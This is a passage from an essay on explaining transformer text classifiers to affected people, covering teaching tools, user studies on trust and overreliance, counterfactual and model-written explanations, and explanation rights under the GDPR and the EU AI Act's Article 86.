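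Cho and colleagues think experimenting with the model may help learners notice what they don't yet understand. This is plausible, but higher scores alongside high self-ratings don't establish it. That would require checking whether the users who felt most confident also scored best.

The same caution applies to the cards, which users rated as the most helpful feature. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that adding written explanations to visualisations raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust among 128 people. The cards' popularity could also reflect a feeling of understanding or trust. There is some evidence that interaction itself helps. Scores were comparatively low on the feed-forward step, the only quiz topic without its own interactive elements, though that topic may just be harder.

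All participants took the quiz straight after studying, so nobody knows how much they remembered a week later.

### Teaching tools for images and translation

*ViT-Explainer* (Hernandez, Fernández-Espinosa and colleagues, 2026) explains a classifier rather than a text generator like GPT-2. Users upload a photograph and follow it through a vision transformer to a label. The tool cuts the image into only nine patches. With the [CLS] token, these give a 10-by-10 grid of attention weights, small enough for users to inspect every number. However, the model has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so each image still produces 384 grids.

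The tool also applies the final classification step to [CLS] after every layer, a technique known as the logit lens, and charts how each class's score changes with depth. The chart might show "dog" overtaking the other labels halfway through the model, but it can't show which patches were responsible.

With only nine patches, the model can usually recognise a dog but sometimes gets the breed wrong. Hernandez and colleagues caution that attention may behave differently with a finer grid.

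Six computer science students, five of whom already knew about deep learning, tested the tool. They gave it an average usability score of 90 out of 100, and five found it particularly helpful for understanding attention between patches. The study had no quiz, so it can't show that the students learned anything. It also included only one beginner, so it provides little evidence about non-experts.

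TransforLearn, an older tool, explains a model that translates English into Chinese. Gao, Shao and colleagues (2023) compared it with blog posts in a study of 16 students new to transformers, eight in each group. The students could consult their material while they answered eight open questions. Those with the tool scored higher on most questions, but the comparison was not always fair, because one question was about the feed-forward network, which the blog posts mentioned without explaining in detail. Cho and colleagues avoided this problem by asking only about topics that all three of their resources covered.

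### From the mechanism to a decision

If a website's classifier rejects one comment and accepts another, a description of the steps it follows can't explain why, because both comments go through the same steps. The difference must come from the words in the comments and the numbers that this classifier learned in training.

None of the questions in the Transformer Explainer quiz concerned a particular decision, and some of its topics don't apply to a BERT classifier.

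| Quiz topic | Significant or marginal advantage of the tool | Relevance to a BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| How a transformer generates text | none reported | none, because it outputs a label |
| The overall structure | over the video (*p* = 0.026) | partial |
| Tokens and embeddings | none reported | yes |
| Queries, keys, values and multiple heads (two questions) | marginal over both (*p* = 0.056) | yes |
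| The purpose of the feed-forward step | none reported | yes |
| Temperature and the choice of the next token | over the blog post (*p* = 0.011) | none |

The clearest advantage was thus on questions about generation, which are irrelevant to BERT classifiers. They would apply to a prompted classifier, because it generates its label, but answering them still wouldn't explain why it gave a particular label.

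A learner with a perfect score still wouldn't know that "not" raised the toy classifier's positive score for "The plot was not boring" and "boring" lowered it. Learning that takes numbers from the classifier itself, which no general lesson includes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar trade-off in their own design, which gives up some of the connection between the input text and the model's decisions in order to explain the model's operations to beginners.

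General knowledge of how transformers work is still useful because people who have it know what to ask for, such as the value vectors that a map of attention weights doesn't show.

A lesson can also cover one classifier instead of transformers in general, as the tutorials on fake hotel reviews by Lai and colleagues do. Participants in their larger experiments said the training was useful, but they still could not see why certain words counted as deceptive. Knowing how a classifier tends to label text helps people predict its labels, but it doesn't necessarily give them a reason for those labels that they can accept or dispute.

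### Whether general knowledge prevents misreading

The best argument for teaching people how attention works is that it could keep them from reading too much into a heat map. Someone who knows that attention weights must sum to 1 has reason to suspect that a full stop shaded dark on the map is only receiving spare weight. None of the studies of teaching tools tested this by showing people a misleading attention map after the lesson, so the evidence comes from other kinds of AI systems.

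The most direct experiment goes against the argument. Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, sent 410 people on a virtual mushroom hunt. An app classified pictures of mushrooms, and participants had to pick only the edible ones. In a two-by-two design, participants received extra information about how the AI worked, explanations of its individual predictions based on importance scores and example images, both, or neither.

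The explanations of individual predictions improved people's choices and made their trust more appropriate. Neither the lesson about how the AI worked nor people's prior knowledge of AI had a detectable effect on performance. This supports the distinction between understanding a system and understanding its decisions, at least for this task. But the lesson may have been too short to help, and the study used an image app, so the result may not apply to a text classifier with an attention view.

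A lesson can also make people trust a model less without making them better at telling which of its answers are wrong. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* reports that people still relied too much on incorrect recommendations after a lesson, and the project's summary adds that the lesson made them reject more of the correct ones.

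There is somewhat better evidence that experience with AI helps people understand explanations. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a display that ranked job applicants. The managers judged five statements about it as true, false or impossible to tell, first without an explanation and then with one. When the explanation listed the important features, managers who rated their own AI literacy as high improved from 1.98 to 3.35 correct answers. The other managers' scores hardly changed.

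This is consistent with the idea that knowledge helps people interpret importance scores. But that group had started unusually low. Equally confident managers in the other two groups began at 2.29 and 2.48, so part of the improvement may be chance. No group saw the plain display twice, so the effect of the explanation cannot be separated from that of practice.

Another version of the display, the closest to a lesson about the system, described the criteria the system generally used for ranking. With this version, scores fell at every level of AI literacy, for example from 2.48 to 2.04 among the most confident managers. Yet the display's average rating, which covered qualities such as transparency and usefulness, rose from 2.85 to 3.11. As with the video about transformers, people's impressions were a poor guide to what they had understood.

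More knowledge may not help beyond some point. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes research in which people with moderate AI literacy had the best-calibrated trust, while very experienced users sometimes relied on AI too much. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) reports that people followed wrong recommendations even when they had been told the system's confidence was very low and had the expertise to understand this. Still, they rejected wrong recommendations more often than correct ones, so their knowledge or judgement may have helped a little.

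One question in the TransforLearn study asked students to identify the key words of a sentence from a grid of attention weights. Students who used the tool did much better on this question than those who read the blog posts, and Gao and colleagues count this as a success in connecting the model to its task. But a student who learns to find key words this way may become more confident that attention weights show which words matter, a reading that general knowledge of transformers was supposed to prevent.

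## Explanations that a person affected by a decision can use

A person can know how transformers work and still not know why a classifier misread their review, complaint or job application. They can use an explanation if it lets them do at least one of four things: understand the reason for the decision, notice a mistake in it, contest it, or change the outcome. An explanation can serve one of these uses but not another. For example, an applicant who is told "Your letter did not mention a licence" knows what to add next time, but not whether the employer was right to require one. The Austrian social ministry's guidance for businesses (Sozialministerium, 2025) stresses contesting, because people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

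Suppose a film site uses the toy classifier to decide whether a review raises or lowers a film's rating. One person writes "The plot was not boring", and the classifier rightly labels it positive. Another writes "The plot was not good". Assume that "good" gets a weight of 0.20, as "boring" did, and would add 1.5 to the logit at full weight. The logit is then 0.20 × 1.5 + 0.15 × 6 = 1.20, so the classifier labels the complaint positive with a probability of 77%. Both writers may ask for a reason, but only the second has a wrong label to contest.

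### Contrastive and selected reasons

Tim Miller's influential review of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), finds that people who want an explanation ask why something happened instead of a particular alternative, which Miller calls the foil. They expect a few selected causes, not a complete list. A statistical generalisation rarely satisfies them without a cause behind it, so "reviews with 'not' are usually positive" would be a poor answer. Explanations are also social, in that a good explainer takes into account what the other person already believes.

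*Explainable AI* (2017), by Miller and colleagues, describes the typical question as "Why P rather than Q?" It cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that this is often easier to answer than "Why P?", because the answer needs only the difference between the two cases. To explain why "The plot was not boring" was classified as positive rather than negative, the site can point to "not" without describing the softmax, the residual connections or [SEP].

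Not all philosophers accept this account. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive, and argues that older theories of explanation could handle the contrast anyway. The film site can still give a contrastive answer even if some explanations are not contrastive.

Choosing the foil is a more practical difficulty. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) objects that many methods choose it on technical grounds, for example by taking the nearest other class, when they should use the answer the person had in mind. With two labels there is only one other class, but the writer may still be comparing their review with a friend's similar one that was classified as negative. Explaining why their own review was classified as positive rather than negative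 would then not answer their question.

Selecting which reasons to show also carries a risk. Miller notes that people select causes in a biased way, and a company making the selection has its own interests. It could truthfully cite the word "not" as a reason and omit that the classifier counts "not" as praise in every review. Miller's evidence is also about how people explain things to one another, so it is a good guide to what they will ask a classifier's operator for, but it can't show that the answer will help them catch an error.

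### Attention views and embedding maps against the four uses

| Use | Attention view | Embedding map |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the reason | Names words, but not whether they counted for or against the label | Names no words, only texts with similar representations |
| Notice a mistake | Possible if an irrelevant word is dark | Possible if the neighbouring texts are plainly different |
| Contest the decision | Offers no claim that the person could dispute | Offers no claim that the person could dispute |
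| Change the outcome | Doesn't show the effect of changing a word | Can show how close the text is to the boundary, if one axis is the logit |

For the review "The plot was not good", wrongly labelled positive, an attention view that leaves out the special tokens would give "good" the darkest colour and "not" a slightly paler one. A person would judge the review by the same two words, so the view looks sensible despite the wrong label. The classifier's mistake is in whether "not" counts towards a positive or a negative label, which attention weights don't show. An embedding map would place the review among the positive ones, but the review's writer already knows from the label that it was classed as positive.

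Attention and embedding visualisations can still help a developer who can run further tests, but the person affected by a decision can't run any and receives only what the site's operators choose to send.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, and courts have begun to define what that explanation must contain. In the main case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The case is about credit, not text, but the court's reasoning doesn't depend on the type of data.

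Dun & Bradstreet gave CK an explanation that was easy to understand but apparently untrue. It told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court, the information the company sent also suggested that CK's credit standing was very good, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to hand over the data, the mathematical formula and the value CK had received for each factor. The Court of Justice instead held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the system used, however complex the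 system is. The Court based these requirements on the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people express their view and contest the decision.

For profiling like CK's, the Court added that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. Austria could not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule.

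The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It would cover software that rejects job applications by itself, but is unlikely to cover a film site's rating.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act reaches further in one respect. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, so a human may have made the final choice. The system must be listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes uses in employment, education and access to essential services, but Article 86 excludes the critical infrastructure systems under point 2 of that list. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give them "clear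 and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

The Article 86 right to an explanation applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one, and other EU or national law can restrict it. A contribution from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, therefore expects the right to have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. This is BEUC's interpretation, as Article 86 doesn't mention challenging a decision.

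#### When Article 86 applies

Consumer guidance from the Sozialministerium (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which Article 86 applies. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, has complicated this. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, leaves Article 86 and the general starting date of 2 August unchanged but postpones the rules on high-risk systems. These include the rules on which systems count as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The postponed rules now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

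The effect on Article 86 has to be inferred. One argument is that the right already exists, because Annex III lists the systems and Article 86 is in force. Another is that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, so the right would have no effect until December 2027. Anyone who invokes Article 86 before then can expect the second argument in reply.

Under the amended transition rule, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this restriction also covers Article 86, so older systems may be exempt from it for longer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

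#### Whether a heat map could be enough

Neither law mentions attention or heat maps, so what follows is also inference. A heat map alone would probably fail the GDPR standard. It is concise, but someone untrained can't tell from it whether a word helped or harmed them, and an attention map may not show the principles "actually applied". Under the GDPR's preamble, which the judgment quotes, explanations should use plain language and "additionally, where appropriate, visualisation", so a picture can accompany an explanation but is unlikely to replace one. A general explanation of how transformers work would probably fail too, because the Court rejected detailed descriptions of every step.

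Article 86 seems even harder to satisfy with a heat map, because a visualisation of a classifier's internals doesn't show how a person used its score or what else affected the decision. If a recruiter rejects an applicant after seeing the score, the applicant is entitled to an explanation of both.

### Five explanations of one review

| Explanation | What the writer of "The plot was not boring" would get | What it assumes |
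|---|---|---|
| Highlighted text | "not" in dark green, "boring" in pale red | The scores match what the classifier used, and the writer reads the colours correctly |
| Highlights in words | "'Not' counted most towards the positive label. 'Boring' counted slightly against it." | The scores match what the classifier used, and the sentence matches the scores |
| Counterfactual | "Without 'not', the label would be negative." | Deleting the word is a fair change |
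| Similar past cases | Two or three earlier reviews with their labels | The cases resemble the review in whatever decided the label |
| Reason written by a language model | "The writer denies that the plot was boring, which is mild praise." | The reason has some connection to what the classifier did |

The model-written reason in the last row is a correct reading of the sentence, but it misdescribes the toy classifier, which counts "not" as praise on its own. Most people would probably prefer this reason to the others.

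Highlighted text is the easiest explanation to produce once a method has given each word a signed score. Red and green show the writer whether each word counted for or against a classification, which helped readers in the study of fake hotel reviews. People can still misread the colours when words are long or sit next to darkly highlighted ones. Putting the scores into a sentence avoids some of these errors.

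### Putting highlights into words

Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, studied how to turn a map of importance scores into a sentence. They distinguish whether the scores are faithful to the classifier from whether the sentence is faithful to the scores, a difference that fluent wording tends to obscure. The sentence is unfaithful to the scores if it cites a word that isn't in the text or presents evidence against the label as evidence for it. Even a sentence that describes the scores accurately will not explain the classifier correctly if the scores themselves are wrong.

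A sentence also has to leave most words out. Feldhus and colleagues measure how much it retains by

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{sum of the scores of the words mentioned}}{\text{sum of all scores}}$$

ignoring the signs. In the toy example the contributions are 0.90 for "not" and −0.30 for "boring", so a sentence that mentions only "not" has a coverage of 0.90/1.20, or 75%.

Two methods were used to turn maps of word scores into sentences. In one, a program looked for groups of nearby words with high scores and inserted them into fixed templates. In the other, GPT-3.5 was given the text with a score in brackets after each word, as in "not (0.90) boring (-0.30)", and asked to explain the map. The scores came from integrated gradients for BERT classifiers of film reviews and news topics.

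Ten people saw texts with different displays and guessed which label BERT gave each one. They also rated each display from 1 to 7. Each table cell gives the figure for film reviews, then the figure for news.

| Display | Labels guessed correctly | The same, when BERT was wrong | Helpfulness | Ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 90.8%, 79.8% | 74.5%, 70.2% | 4.73, 5.26 | 4.35, 5.02 |
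| Template sentence | 87.5%, 79.5% | 63.9%, 69.4% | 4.46, 4.65 | 4.67, 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5 sentence | 94.1%, 77.6% | 84.7%, 64.5% | 5.80, 5.63 | 5.88, 5.77 |

The GPT-3.5 sentences did best on every measure for film reviews. For news, they still got the highest ratings, but people who read them guessed the fewest labels correctly. Template sentences were slightly easier to understand than heat maps for film reviews and slightly harder for news, and they didn't lead to better guesses for either.

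All ten participants had a background in computational linguistics, so the study doesn't show how well lay readers would do. Feldhus and colleagues expect that template sentences alone won't satisfy such readers. Some of GPT-3.5's success may also come from hints in its sentences. The researchers deleted the label and close synonyms, but the tone of a sentence about "positive experiences" can still reveal the answer.

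GPT-3.5 also made mistakes that a reader could not have noticed from the sentence alone. It once changed "good premise" to "bad premise", which reversed the evidence. On film reviews it interpreted negative scores correctly in only 72.5% of cases, apparently because it treated a negative score as negative sentiment. It named fewer of the highest-scoring words than the templates did, and seemed to avoid unintuitive ones such as function words, which include "not". However, it questioned 55% of BERT's wrong labels for film reviews and 23% for news without being told to. Newer models would probably make fewer copying errors, but they may be just as likely to give a plausible explanation instead of reporting an odd score accurately.

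### Counterfactuals

A program produces a counterfactual by changing the text and rerunning the classifier to find a small change that flips the label. Deleting "not" from "The plot was not boring" flips the toy classifier's label, so the site can truthfully state that without "not" the label would be negative. This method doesn't need attention weights, gradients or any theory of what happens inside the model. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions* points out that when a label has two classes, a counterfactual is nearly the same as an answer to "why P rather than Q?" With ten news topics they differ, because a change can flip the label to a topic the person never asked about.

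A true counterfactual can still mislead. "Without 'not', the label would be negative" sounds as if the classifier understood the sentence, since "The plot was boring" is a negative review, so the writer would have no reason to suspect a flaw. The same kind of test is much more revealing for "The plot was not good". Deleting "not" leaves a logit of about 0.35 and lowers the positive probability from 77% to 59%. The label doesn't flip, so a program that searches only for flips would report nothing about "not". But a site that told the writer "the word 'not' made your review count as more positive" would have given them what they need to object.

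Several small changes can also flip the same label, so someone has to choose which to show. A change the person can make is more useful for getting a different outcome, while one that exposes a doubtful criterion is more useful for contesting the decision. For example, an applicant can't act on "You would have been accepted if you were 30", but it gives them strong grounds for a complaint. In a repetitive review, there may be no single deletion that changes the label.

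There seems to be little evidence on how people affected by text classifiers use counterfactuals. Arora and colleagues' participants could test their own edits on the classifier, but without a further explanation they still predicted its labels only slightly better than chance. A few true statements about single texts apparently don't give people an understanding of the classifier, though they may not need one to contest a single decision.

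### Similar past cases

A program can find similar cases by comparing the new text's final [CLS] representation with those of earlier texts. This assumes that closeness reflects what decided the label, which often isn't true. In the earlier example of four reviews, the closest pairs shared a topic but not a label. Comparing texts along the direction that the final layer uses would avoid this error, but it could return reviews that have nothing in common except their score.

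Past cases are most useful for a complaint about unequal treatment. If the site labelled "The acting was not good" negative and "The plot was not good" positive, the second writer can point to the inconsistency without knowing anything about the model. The expert in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* similarly wanted CK to receive a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's own. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that if such a list contains other people's data, the company must submit the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

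The user studies described earlier used example images instead of texts, and they don't show how much the examples helped on their own.

### Reasons written by a language model

A developer can ask a language model to justify another classifier's label, or ask one model for both the label and the reason. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) used the second approach for law in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*. Their models take a description of a case and a statute, predict whether the statute applies, and explain why. They can also explain why a statute does not apply, which answers the kind of contrastive question a layperson might ask.

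Pawar and colleagues hope that users will discard wrong predictions because the explanations for them won't make sense. This works only if models produce worse explanations for wrong predictions than for right ones, and if users can tell the difference.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people. Participants used a short table of facts to predict whether a student would pass a course, or whether someone earned more than a set amount. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time. Some also saw a reason written by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

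The reasons made no significant difference to accuracy (*p* = 0.44). People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral reason than without one (*p* = 0.03). In an exploratory analysis, much of this increase came from wrong predictions, and people shown only the prediction were better at telling which ones to reject. Extremely persuasive reasons slowed participants down but did not increase reliance further, perhaps because participants found them overdone. About 30% of people shown the prediction alone or with a neutral reason were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with about 23% of those given a persuasive reason, but this difference was not significant.

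Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they had more chances to become suspicious than someone who receives a single letter. The explanations were also honest, in that they argued for what the model had predicted. According to Marusich and colleagues, Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations by language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

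*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the opposite on logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

| Support | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Prediction with probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
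| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Judging from the figures, the AI was right on about 60% of the questions, so people who saw its written reasons did better than the AI alone. This is a considerable success, unlike Bansal and colleagues' earlier experiment, in which written arguments for similar questions brought no gain. Even so, people left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected.

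The two 2026 studies may disagree because they used different tasks. An LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument, so a careful reader can find a bad step in the reasoning, but a table of facts about a stranger isn't enough to check an argument about their income. A person affected by a text classifier can check only part of an explanation. They know what they meant by "not good" and can reject a reason that misreads it, but they can't check whether the reason describes how the classifier reached its decision.

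One proposed remedy is to explain why a system is uncertain instead of justifying its label. *Show me the evidence* (2026) compares these two kinds of explanation for a fact-checking system, on the hypothesis that explaining uncertainty reduces overreliance. For the first film review, such an explanation would mention that the classifier's confidence was only 65% and that "boring" had counted against the label. Another remedy is to link to the evidence, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people inspect linked sources while they work on a task, even though links can reduce overreliance. Few people would probably open an attention view behind a "learn more" button, and even fewer would be able to use it.

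People's preferences don't show whether an explanation is well sourced, because a badly sourced story can persuade them too. Marusich and colleagues cite a study by David Martens and colleagues (2025) in which 93% of general users found stories based on SHAP scores more convincing than the scores alone. The figure for stories based on counterfactuals was 90%. The SHAP stories also tended to improve people's understanding of the model's reasoning, so a well-sourced story can inform as well as persuade.

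### Checking an expert view before showing anything

An attention view can still contribute to a usable explanation if someone treats it as a source of suggestions and checks them first. There is separate evidence for each step of the procedure below, but none yet on how well the whole procedure serves the people affected. The example is "The plot was not good", which the site labelled positive.

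1. **Find candidate words.** An analyst uses attention weights multiplied by gradients, which did better in erasure tests than attention alone. For the toy this gives +0.90 for "not" and +0.30 for "good".
2. **Test them on the classifier.** Deleting "not" lowers the positive probability from 77% to 59%, and replacing it with a placeholder that contributes nothing lowers it to 57%. Deleting "plot" changes the probability by about one point at most. Both ways of removing "not" agree, and its effect is much larger than that of an ordinary word.
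3. **Write the sentence and check it against the results.** A program can confirm that every quoted word is in the text, that the direction is right and that the coverage is high enough.
4. **Ask someone who knows the subject whether the reason is a good one.** An editor would see at once that "not good" is criticism and that the classifier has counted "not" as praise. The site should then correct the label and look for other reviews with the same fault.

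Some sources for the first step suit the task better than others. Pawar and colleagues' attention model encodes each sentence of a case separately and has separate attention weights for each statute. A large weight therefore refers to the sentence it highlights and to one statute, which isn't true of a weight in a late layer of BERT. Later layers can still use that sentence as evidence for or against the statute, so these weights also need testing before anyone calls a sentence the reason.

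For the third step, a language model can do part of the checking. Marusich and colleagues describe Explingo, a system by Alexandra Zytek and colleagues (2024) that uses one model to turn SHAP scores into a story and a second to grade the story for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The grader compares the story with the scores, so it could catch "bad premise" written in place of "good premise". It can't catch scores that are wrong about the classifier, so the second step has to be done before this one. Feldhus and colleagues wrote that no reliable general method existed for auditing model-written reasons, so a template is safer where a wrong sentence could lead to someone losing a job.

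The message to the writer could then be short: "Our software counted your review as positive, mainly because it treated the word 'not' as praise. An editor has read the review and changed the label to negative. If you disagree, you can reply to this message." This tells the writer what the software relied on, what a person did afterwards and how to object. If the editor had kept the positive label, the message would also need to give the editor's reason.

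When the tests disagree, or no single word makes much difference, the site should say which text the software used, what label it gave and with what confidence, and have a person review the decision on request. Giving a simple reason that the tests don't support would be worse, because the writer might argue against it and never learn what decided the label.
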